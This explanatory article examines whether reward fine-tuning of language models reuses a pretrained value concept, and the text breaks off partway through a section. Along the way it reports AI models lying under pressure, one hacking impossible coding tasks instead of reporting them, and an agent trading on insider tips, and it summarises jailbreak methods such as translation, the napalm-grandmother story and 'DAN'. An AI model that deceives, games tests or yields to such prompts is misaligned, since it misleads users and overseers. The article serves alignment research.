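# Whether reusing a pretrained concept is the cheapest way for gradient descent to fit a reward signal

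## How a pretrained network is fitted to a reward signal

Developers first train a language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a very large body of human text. They then train it further on a reward signal, which consists of scores for its outputs from human raters, a second network that imitates those raters, or an automatic grader. After the first stage, the network may already contain a value concept, an internal representation of what people value or of what is good for them. Some researchers expect the second stage to reuse this concept by linking the model's behaviour to it, because this seems to take a smaller change to the network than building anything new. Whether they are right is an open question in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want.

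### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the gradient step

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion of them. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over the text.

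This objective doesn't favour good answers, because a network that predicts internet forums well has to predict the rude and mistaken posts too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Fine-tuning, the second stage, is meant to train the network to do the latter.

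Both stages proceed by small steps. For a batch of examples the computer works out the gradient of the loss, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. It then moves all the weights $\theta$ a little the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step. Fine-tuning differs from pretraining in that it starts from the pretrained weights, and its steps add up to a total change $\Delta\theta$ in those weights. The gradient provides information only about small changes to the current weights, and the procedure never compares finished solutions with one another. What pretraining has left in the network therefore affects the direction fine-tuning takes.

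A step on one example also changes the output on others, which is why training on some tens of thousands of prompts can alter the answers to all the rest. Ren and Sutherland derived the size of this effect in 2024. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies their formula to models that refuse harmless requests, a step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$ changes the log-probabilities at another prompt $x'$ by approximately

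$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

Here $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw output scores on the training example, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. $A$ converts raw scores into log-probabilities at $x'$. The middle term $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the product of the gradients of the outputs at the two prompts, and it is large when the same weights influence both outputs in the same way. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as the similarity of two examples in the model's gradient space. If a pretrained network already uses a shared internal feature to handle two prompts, training on the first should also change the output for the second. The formula is exact only for very small steps, and it is harder to apply to whole responses because each token depends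 on the ones before, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* considers only the first token.

### Directions in activation space

While a transformer (the architecture of most current language models) processes a text, it holds a long list of numbers, the activations, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds the result of its computation back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

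A list of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and according to the linear representation hypothesis networks store concepts as directions in that space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activations for a text $\ell$ as

$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i$$

where $z_i(\ell)$ is the value of feature $i$ in the text (how positive its sentiment is, whether it is about dogs) and $a_i$ is the direction that stands for the feature. To read the feature back, one takes the inner product with a probe vector $b_i$, chosen so that $\langle b_i, f(\ell)\rangle \approx z_i(\ell)$. Each row of a layer's input matrix takes just such an inner product. A later layer that needs the feature can therefore pick it up in a single step.

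A linear probe cannot always read a feature that the network has written linearly. The probe for feature $i$ returns $\sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$, so other features interfere with the reading unless $b_i$ is nearly orthogonal to their directions. Garg and colleagues prove that when at most $k$ of the $m$ features are active in any one text, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store all the features and read them linearly, and that this is close to the minimum. A non-linear decoder would need only about $k \log(m/k)$. The activations can therefore contain a concept that a one-step linear readout cannot recover, and the network would need further computation before it could use that concept.

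Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats steering as a way to adapt a model without changing its weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the effect grows roughly in proportion to the size of the multiple within a moderate range, and tapers off beyond it. Successful steering is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows that changing the information changes the output, not just that the information is present.

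The linear representation hypothesis does not hold for every concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list truthfulness, honesty and sycophancy among the concepts for which researchers have reported directions, but they also give counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. They argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. The definition can greatly affect the result. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on OthelloGPT, a small network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white stones, the description the researchers tried first, reached 62–75% accuracy, whereas probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%, which showed that the network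 did represent the state of the board.

### Representing a concept and acting on it

A model can recognize an honest reply and still write a dishonest one. Suppose a prospective buyer asks about a used car with a known fault. When the model is shown two draft replies, only one of which mentions the fault, and asked which is more honest, it picks the right one. When it is asked to write the seller's reply itself, it leaves the fault out. In the first task, the question makes the output depend on the drafts' honesty. In the second, the weights connecting the honesty direction to the words of the reply are weak, or other features outweigh that direction.

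Developers sometimes want a gap between what a model represents and what it asserts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should have a representation of it but should not assert it in half of its answers. In other cases the gap is a fault. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared what models output on prompts that elicit their beliefs with what they output under pressure to lie. Highly capable models tended to give correct facts on more than 70% of the belief prompts, yet no model shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate but, if anything, less honest (a rank correlation of about −0.6 between compute and honesty). The 46% figure does not estimate honesty in ordinary use, because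 the benchmark applies pressure on purpose and the models date from early 2025 or before. The results do show that models with accurate knowledge can still often fail to answer honestly.

To reuse a pretrained concept, gradient descent would have to change the weights so that an existing direction begins to control what the model writes.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The InstructGPT procedure became the template for training on human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these by ordinary next-token prediction. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as chosen ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). They used the pairs to train a reward model, a network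 that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and then trained the language model to write responses with high scores.

To turn choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

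The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative log-probability of the choices that the raters made:

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

When the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability is one half and the loss on the pair is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both doesn't change the fit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the ambiguity extends beyond such shifts, since many reward functions fit the same preference data.

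Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer, which turns activations into token scores, with a linear layer that has a single output. The score is $\langle w, h(x,y) \rangle$, where $h$ is the final activation vector and $w$ acts as a probe vector, except that training also changes the layers that produce $h$.

The labels reflect the people who gave them. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They described the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values. The label process is everything that produces the reward in practice, including the raters' errors, habits and instructions.

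### The KL penalty and direct preference optimization

In the last stage the language model (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization raises the probability of those that score well. Training needs reinforcement learning here because writing means picking discrete tokens, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass back through the picks. The objective has two parts:

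$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the new model $\pi$. It measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Penalizing this divergence keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty applies to outputs, so two very different changes to the weights receive the same penalty if they produce the same response probabilities.

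This objective has an exact optimum, which Rafailov and colleagues took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that the starting model finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum prefers the better-scored one by 2.7 to 1; at $\beta = 0.1$ it does so by about 22,000 to 1. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Hence, as Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models that rank every pair of responses alike can still lead to different policies.

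Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

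Direct preference optimization replaces two stages of training with one, which uses a fixed set of pairs and requires no sampling from the model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint is still implicitly present through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. At the first step, the model equals its reference, so both log-probability ratios are zero and every pair has the same weight.

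### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. A low-rank adapter leaves a pretrained matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. In the version of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + B A x$$

with $B$ of size $d \times r$, $A$ of size $r \times k$, and a rank $r$ far below $d$ and $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers and a rank-one adapter 24,576.

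At rank one, $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. The adapter takes the inner product of $A$ with the incoming activations and adds $B$, scaled by the result, to the layer's output. It therefore reads one direction and writes another, which is about the simplest form a new link between a concept and behaviour could take. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two could suffice even on GPT-3. However, their large-scale tests included turning questions into database queries and summarising conversations, and a low rank does not by itself show which direction the adapter has learned to read.

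### An assistant trained on ambiguous pairs

A developer might train an assistant on preference pairs in which the better answer is usually longer and usually the one raters like. In one pair, a user asks whether she can take two common painkillers together. One response explains which combinations are safe, gives the daily limits and describes the warning signs. The other is just "Yes, that's fine." The raters choose the first.

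Suppose the network represents three features of a response: how good it is for the user ($z_g$), how long it is ($z_l$), and how much a rater would approve of it ($z_a$). The first is the value concept and the third an approval concept. Length is a shortcut feature, a property that predicts the reward in training without being what the reward was meant to measure. If the score is a weighted sum of the three, the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair becomes

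$$-\log \sigma\big(w_g\, \Delta z_g + w_l\, \Delta z_l + w_a\, \Delta z_a\big)$$

where each $\Delta z$ is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. For the painkiller pair all three differences are positive, so an increase in any of the three weights lowers the loss.

Real data show the same tendency, but more weakly. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open preference datasets in which raters chose the longer response 56–63% of the time. Telling the features apart requires pairs in which they favour different responses, such as a short correct answer beside a padded wrong one, or an unwelcome truth beside a flattering evasion. RM-Bench, the test set used in the paper, includes pairs of the first kind by design. A language model rewrote responses in plainer styles, and in the Hard split the rejected response is always the longer or more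 heavily formatted one. The assistant's training data contain few such pairs, and some of those are mislabelled because a hurried rater mistook the longer answer for the better one.

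## The argument that reuse is cheapest

Ambiguous preference pairs do not determine which feature will control an assistant's behaviour. The argument that it will be the value concept goes back to John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth asked whether AI might turn out aligned if developers kept scaling up deep learning and using whatever seemed to work. He gave this about a 10% chance.

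### From prediction to a proxy for the proxy

Wentworth begins with a physics model that simulates every molecule of a group of people. The model predicts everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it contains those values. But its predictions alone don't identify which patterns among the molecules amount to a preference, and someone would have to work that out before using the model to rank possible futures by those values. Wentworth calls this mapping the embedding of values in the model, and he uses "pointing to" values to mean specifying the embedding.

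A molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree", yet neural networks trained only to predict often have a neuron or a direction in activation space that responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away, and a network with limited capacity has to use such summaries. He put about 70% probability on networks representing human values in a similarly simple way, as one component of what they learn about humans.

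Wentworth later qualified the claim in comments beneath the post. He wrote that he was confident only about the inputs to human values, in that people care about trees, cars and other people, not about quantum fields. He was much less sure about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the category "tree" does. In a later comment elsewhere, he said that the 70% had referred to the inputs and that he would now put the figure at 85% or more. On that reading, the 70% is not the probability that a network has a simple value concept.

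The last step concerns training on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy for human values, and a learner that fitted them perfectly would have learned the process that produced the labels. But if the learner has access to a pretrained network with a simple embedding of values, it can score well by using that embedding directly. Wentworth describes this as using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy of human values". He gave this step a 10–20% chance, assuming the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%.

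### The window

Wentworth's last step works only if the labels are good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the learner to model in detail the process that produced them. Suppose raters mislabel one pair in ten. If the errors are random, no feature of the responses predicts them, and the value concept remains the best predictor. If most of the errors occur where a hurried rater picked the longer answer, a network that also models hurried raters achieves a lower loss, and with enough data, training can produce such a network.

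Wentworth acknowledged that the window may not exist. He expected most training objectives to miss it, because even a little data would be enough to distinguish the proxy from the values. He hoped developers would try many objectives, keep the systems that seemed to do what people wanted, and so find an objective that works. This adds another proxy, the developers' impressions, and he expected the main failure to be a system optimized to look as if it worked.

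Wentworth roughly halved the estimate for the long run. The method is too unreliable to repeat with ever stronger systems, so an early aligned system would have to help align its successors, and nobody could be sure that it was aligned. But he thought success would be unusually valuable, because the system would pursue a basically correct model of human values and could design a successor without amplifying an initial error. He contrasted this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a utility function from people's behaviour, so it may only approximate their values if those values are not a utility function. A reviewer of the post objected that a version of inverse reinforcement learning that looked for the right kind of object could also recover the true values, and could even share weights with a pretrained network. Wentworth agreed and said he had meant only the versions that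 assume a utility function.

### Four premises about the size of the change

Wentworth wrote that the learner can "easily" score well by using the embedding. He didn't define ease as a small change to the weights. In the comments he spoke of low marginal complexity, meaning that values should take little extra information to specify once a network has learned many other abstractions. The claim that reuse is the cheapest solution for gradient descent turns this into an argument about fine-tuning, with four premises:

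1. The pretrained network holds the value concept in a simple form.
2. Linking behaviour to that concept takes a small change to the weights.
3. Everything else that fits the reward signal takes a larger change.
4. Gradient descent ends at the solution that needs the smallest change.

Let $S$ be the set of weight changes $\Delta\theta$ that fit the reward, and let $c(\Delta\theta)$ be the size of a change. Premise 4 then states that training returns

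$$\Delta\theta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta\theta \in S} c(\Delta\theta)$$

and premise 3 implies that this minimum links behaviour to the value concept. Strictly, these two are enough for the conclusion. The first two premises are the reasons for believing premise 3, since a link to something the network already has should take less change than building a substitute.

The argument must also use the same measure $c$ throughout. A rank-one adapter has few trainable parameters, but training can still move them a long way. Evidence that reuse needs few trainable parameters, and that gradient descent tends to make short total movements, therefore does not show that gradient descent tends to reuse concepts.

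### What follows if a premise fails

A network may lack a simple value concept because it represents people, injuries and promises but not any overall judgement of what is good. Fine-tuning would then have to assemble that judgement, while length and rater approval might already be available as single directions. The easiest solution would probably use one of those directions. The same could happen if the network had the concept in a form that a linear readout cannot recover.

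The network may also hold a simple concept of the wrong thing. A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguished the everyday meaning of "human values" from the definition an ideal philosopher would reach after long reflection. The commenter could not have recognized the philosopher's version even from ten examples. A model of human language would surely contain the everyday version, but the commenter called that version a mess of contradictions and expected an AI that maximized it to produce displays of virtue and group loyalty. The network would then reuse a pretrained concept, as the argument predicts, and the result would still be bad.

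Suppose instead that the concept is present but connecting it to behaviour requires a large change to the model. The MASK results showed that an accurate representation doesn't guarantee a reliable link to behaviour. A link that works for the training prompts may also require much less change than one that works everywhere. Training could then stop at the partial link, and the assistant would behave well only on prompts resembling those it was trained on.

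If some other solution takes less change than reuse, the same argument implies that gradient descent will tend towards that solution instead. *IABIED Book Review* (McAleese, 2026), a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a simple case in which two goals fit one reward. Researchers rewarded an agent in the video game CoinRun for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and rarely collected it. The agent had no concepts from human text to reuse, so the experiment can't show how often a pretrained language model would fail in the same way. It does show that an agent can earn full reward in training while pursuing the wrong goal. An assistant that had learned to write long answers could likewise score well until it faced prompts where longer answers weren't better.

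Fitting the reward is also a matter of degree. When the labels contain systematic errors, a link to the value concept leaves some loss that a model of the label process would remove. Whether that model is a relevant alternative therefore depends on how close the fit must be. A short training run may stop while the value concept fits well enough, but a longer one may go on to learn the more complicated solution.

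Even if reuse did take the smallest total change, gradient descent might not find it, because each step follows the local slope. Suppose the value concept has to pass through two weights, $a$ and $b$, while length needs only one, $c$. For a training example with $z_g = 1$ and $z_l = 1/3$, the output is

$$f = a\,b\,z_g + c\,z_l = ab + \frac{c}{3}$$

and the target is 1. Setting $a = b = 1$ fits the example with a total change of about 1.4 (the square root of 2). Using length alone requires $c = 3$, more than twice as much. Now start from $a = b = 0.001$ and $c = 0$, and minimise the squared error in very small steps. At first the slope for $c$ is over 300 times as steep as the slope for $a$ or $b$, since each of these two has little effect while the other is close to zero. Training ends with length supplying about 70% of the output and the value concept about 30%, after a total change of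 about 2.2. Pretraining may leave the path from the value concept much better developed than this, and then the result would be different. But the example shows that premise 4 doesn't follow from the fact that gradient descent moves in small steps.

Training might still reach the value concept for another reason, despite these failures. For example, better labels could rule out the alternatives that are easier to learn, or developers could discard the systems that had learned them.

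### Reuse as a deliberate technique

One review of Wentworth's post treated reuse as a technique that developers could apply on purpose, setting aside whether it happens by default. The reviewer considered a learner that receives constant observations but only occasional labels. Learning a complicated labeling rule from scratch takes many labels, but far fewer are needed if the rule can be stated briefly in terms of what the learner has already found in the observations.

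A standard bound from learning theory makes the saving concrete. Suppose the true rule takes $b$ bits to describe, and the learner finds a rule of at most that length that agrees with all $m$ labels. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its error rate is below $\varepsilon$ if

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(b \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, a rule of 10,000 bits needs about 139,000 labels. If pretraining has reduced its description to 20 bits, about 370 are enough. Both lengths are invented. Another comment compares this to a stranger who shares no language with you and points to two power outlets, one after the other. You assume he means power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from.

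The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. If they come from fallible raters, a rule describing the raters may fit every label, including mistaken ones that a rule describing human values would not fit. The reviewer therefore wrote that natural abstractions can reduce the need for data but not eliminate it, and that developers still need some account of how the data relate to values.

Deliberate reuse would also let developers look for the concept before training on it. Wentworth thought the main obstacle was identifying the embedding inside a trained network, and that interpretability research and general theory could improve the odds. The commenter who brought up power outlets thought 10% was much too high for the default case. If things did work out this way, he expected the reason to be that people had learned by trial and error how to choose the right concepts and detect when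 they break down. He wanted people to start learning this immediately.

### Found first, displaced later

Another reader argued that training would first find a solution that uses the value concept, because that would be a quick way to do well on the task. Later the model might discover the unnatural proxy goal and maximize that instead. This version of the argument requires a weaker assumption than premise 4, because gradient descent only has to reach the value concept at some point, not end there. The outcome then depends on how long training continues and whether anything preserves the early solution.

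The same reader doubted that the proxy would be slow to appear. People write a great deal about how developers train and score models, so a network that predicts such text well should also represent proxy goals specific to one training task, contrary to the hope that the pretraining text would omit them. The label process would then have the same advantage that human values are supposed to have in the argument.

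David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also relies on the order of events. He argues that a model can learn from pretraining what goal its developers intend before it acquires long-term goals of its own, which would make deception during training very unlikely. A critic replied that human text also contains people's long-term goals and deceptions, so a base model learns those at the same time.

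### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Later authors could point to language models that already behaved well in many settings. McAleese quotes two earlier examples of this reasoning. In *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope cite GPT-4's moral judgements, which mostly matched common sense. They expect models to learn human values easily because values pervade the training text and can't be very complex if almost everyone in a society understands them. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike writes that language models start with detailed knowledge of human preferences and no goals of their own, and that developers find it surprisingly easy to make them behave more nicely. The GPT-4 evidence supports the premise that the model already has the concept, and Leike's remark about training concerns how easily training can link behaviour to it.

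McAleese's own summary goes further than either. He says the theory of alignment by default suggests that an AI learns facts about values from human text and also adopts those values. Premise 1 covers only the learning, and the other three premises are needed to reach the conclusion that the AI adopts the values. He also reports the argument that gradient descent tends to settle in wide, flat regions of the loss, where solutions generalise well. This could support a claim similar to premise 4, but a flat solution needn't be the one closest to the pretrained weights. He found the book's case for pessimism somewhat more convincing overall, though he was unsure.

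Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, restated the argument most directly. He wrote that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and value learning then quickly pushes them into a "good attractor". Some of his evidence came from a test in which an AI trading agent acted on an insider tip. The agent did this nearly 0% of the time when system prompts strongly discouraged such behaviour, and nearly 100% of the time when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the model had been trying to do what its users wanted. If so, the test suggests that the model's behaviour was linked to a concept of what the user wants. That is different from a concept of what is good, because an assistant governed by the latter should not trade illegally whenever someone encourages it to.

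He also cited work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained probes to detect lies, used them to build a reward model, and reduced a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. The probes kept working throughout training, even though the researchers didn't update them. This is closer to a test of reuse, because a representation inside a network supplied the training signal. But the researchers chose that representation themselves, whereas in the default case ordinary labels would have to single it out.

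Readers of the post disputed how honest the models were. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned PDF and received several that looked like what he wanted but that he judged to be invented. Others attributed this to hallucination, since an invented quotation will naturally resemble the one requested. Another reader cited the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to which the model hacked impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to report the problem instead. Training that linked behaviour to passing the tests would be expected to produce this kind of hacking, although a weak link to the value concept could also allow it.

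By January 2026 Leike had further evidence that small interventions work. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Anthropic added some supervised examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling to address one type of misbehaviour by autonomous agents. The measured rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there. Leike presented this as a practical finding and did not claim that training had reused a value concept. He also wrote that an equally capable malicious version of Claude would be easy to make. If so, bad behaviour can be easy to train too, and developers have to rely on the reward signal to tell it from good behaviour, which is a problem wherever the signal is ambiguous. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models score as more aligned on several measures, but describes the improvement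 as too small for the higher stakes.

### Jailbreaks as a test

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) argues that if training readily reuses human values, "don't help people cause obvious serious harm" should be among the easiest rules to instil. The rule is conceptually simple and common in the pretraining text, and developers have reinforced it for years. Yet people have kept finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. They have translated requests into Zulu, put them in the past tense or embedded them in JSON files, and new methods have appeared as developers patched the old ones. The post concludes that the models learned narrow proxies that produce refusals on prompts like those in training.

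Some commenters replied that a language model can simulate many characters, and that a prompt telling it to play "DAN", who will do anything, brings in a different character without changing the usual assistant's values. Jeremy Andreoletti answered that alignment by default should make it easy both to train an aligned character and to make that character dominant, even against hostile prompts. He considered jailbreaks strong evidence that it is not easy to make the character dominant, and weaker evidence that it is not easy to train one.

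Jailbreaks differ in what they imply about reuse. In a well-known example, a user says his late grandmother used to sing him to sleep with the recipe for napalm, and asks to hear it again. One commenter pointed out that if the story were true, answering would do no further harm, so the trick may work because the model's refusals depend on a judgement about harm. Strings of apparent gibberish also work, but they supply no false facts that could change that judgement. Translating a request doesn't change how harmful it is either. When a translated request succeeds although the model can still recognize the harm, the model may well have the value concept, but the link that training made to it doesn't extend to that prompt.

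## What it takes for a network to hold a value concept that can be reused

Premise 1 is that pretraining leaves a simple value concept in the network. Natural selection favoured early humans who left many descendants, but none of them had a concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive. By contrast, a network pretrained on human text already has concepts of goodness, harm and fairness when reward training starts. Whether these amount to a value concept that a small change could link to behaviour depends partly on what kind of concept "human values" is.

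### Why networks represent trees

Consider a tree on the far side of a valley. The exact position of each of its molecules makes almost no difference to anything on this side, because the random motion of the air in between drowns out the effect. The tree's height and species, and whether it is in leaf, do make a difference. If $X$ is the full state of the tree and $Y$ is anything far away, a summary $s(X)$ for which

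$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid s(X))$$

loses almost nothing that would help to predict $Y$. In *Alignment By Default*, a natural abstraction must also be a summary that doesn't depend much on what exactly counts as far away. Since any network with limited capacity needs such summaries, Wentworth expects networks with different architectures and training data to arrive at many of the same concepts.

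One commenter thought that the naturalness of a concept comes in degrees and depends on the learner as well as the world. For example, people can understand the category "a head or a thumb but no other body part", but it hardly ever occurs to them when they look at a picture. Brains and image networks both favour patterns that recur and are localized in space and time. But the learner's design can also make its concepts differ from human ones. Convolutional image classifiers, for example, rely more on texture than on shape, although shape seems the more natural cue to people. Wentworth replied that convolution should favour repeating patterns, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture.

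### Sharing a concept of liberty without agreeing on its worth

Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them from heuristics that happened to help people reproduce. A tree is an equally haphazard product of evolution, he says, and the concept "tree" still summarises what matters about it at a distance. But he compares values to a tree's branching pattern, which is a property of the tree, rather than to the tree itself.

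The commenter with the head-or-thumb example got Wentworth to limit his confidence to the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about. These inputs differ from the values themselves. For example, two people can share the concept of liberty and still disagree about why it matters or how much of it to give up for safety. Their disagreement depends on sharing the concept, because otherwise they would be talking about different things.

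Suppose the inputs are features $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that probe vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ can read, and that someone's overall judgement is a weighted sum of them. A single direction then reads the judgement:

$$\Big\langle \sum_i c_i b_i,\; f(\ell) \Big\rangle \approx \sum_i c_i z_i(\ell)$$

This gives premise 1 only limited support, because it holds for any weights $c_i$, including those of a fanatic. Representing the inputs makes every weighted sum of them readable, but doesn't single one out. The training labels would then have to supply the weights, unless pretraining had already made one weighting prominent, and which weighting is prominent may differ between base models. If the inputs interact, for instance because a risk is acceptable only if the person bearing it has consented, no weighted sum is enough.

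Another participant in these discussions called human values a heavily reflective concept, because its boundary depends partly on the internals of whoever is judging. That makes it harder to learn from facts about the environment alone. It is somewhat easier for a network trained to predict people, because the training text is full of their judgements. But the network also has to predict people who judge differently, so it needs to represent many sets of values.

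### Four conditions for cheap reuse

A network might "know human values" only in the sense in which Wentworth's molecular simulation does. The argument that reuse is cheap needs more than that, namely a concept that meets four conditions:

1. A simple readout, such as a single linear probe, recovers it.
2. It is strong, meaning that its activation varies a good deal between inputs.
3. It is present at the layers and token positions where the network computes its output.
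4. It is distinct from its near-copies, the similar concepts that agree with it on most inputs.

A probe can be perfectly accurate on a weak feature, because it can make up for small activations with large weights. Suppose the value concept differs by 0.02 between a good and a bad response, while length differs by 2. To score the good response two points higher, a reward model needs a weight of 100 if it uses the value concept, but only 1 if it uses length. Feature strength also affects how quickly gradient descent starts to use a feature.

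Where a concept forms matters because a transformer computes in a fixed order. If a concept forms only in the last layers, earlier layers cannot use it at that position. Similarly, a judgement formed at the end of the user's question can influence the reply only if attention, which moves information between tokens, carries it to later positions.

The value concept has at least three near-copies: what people say they value, what a good assistant would do, and what raters approve of. They usually agree, but each pair can come apart, as in these invented cases:

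| Pair of concepts | A case where they separate |
|---|---|
| What people value; what they say they value | A novelist asks for harsh criticism, but what she really wants is encouragement to finish the book. |
| What people value; what a good assistant would do | An assistant handling a firm's invoices sees that a struggling supplier hasn't been paid. People would want him paid, but a good assistant alerts the owner and doesn't send the money on its own authority. |
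| What people value; what raters approve of | A patient wants to get well. Raters like a confident answer about his medicine, and none of them can tell that it is wrong. |
| What people say they value; what a good assistant would do | A user says that nothing matters more to him than losing ten kilos in two weeks. A good assistant warns him that this is dangerous. |
| What people say they value; what raters approve of | Raters say they prefer short answers, then choose the long one. |
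| What a good assistant would do; what raters approve of | A coding assistant admits that it couldn't fix a bug. Raters prefer a response that falsely claims success. |

If a network represents two of these concepts with nearly the same direction, linking behaviour to one also links it to the other. If the directions are distinct, training may reuse either, and an assistant whose behaviour is linked to the approval concept would tell the patient what the raters liked.

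### Moral directions in pretrained networks

Much of the evidence uses Moral Foundations Theory, the psychological theory that moral judgement draws on several separate concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these concerns in seven base models and their fine-tuned versions. For each concern, they averaged a model's activations over short scenarios about it, subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios, and used the difference as the direction for that concern. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern.

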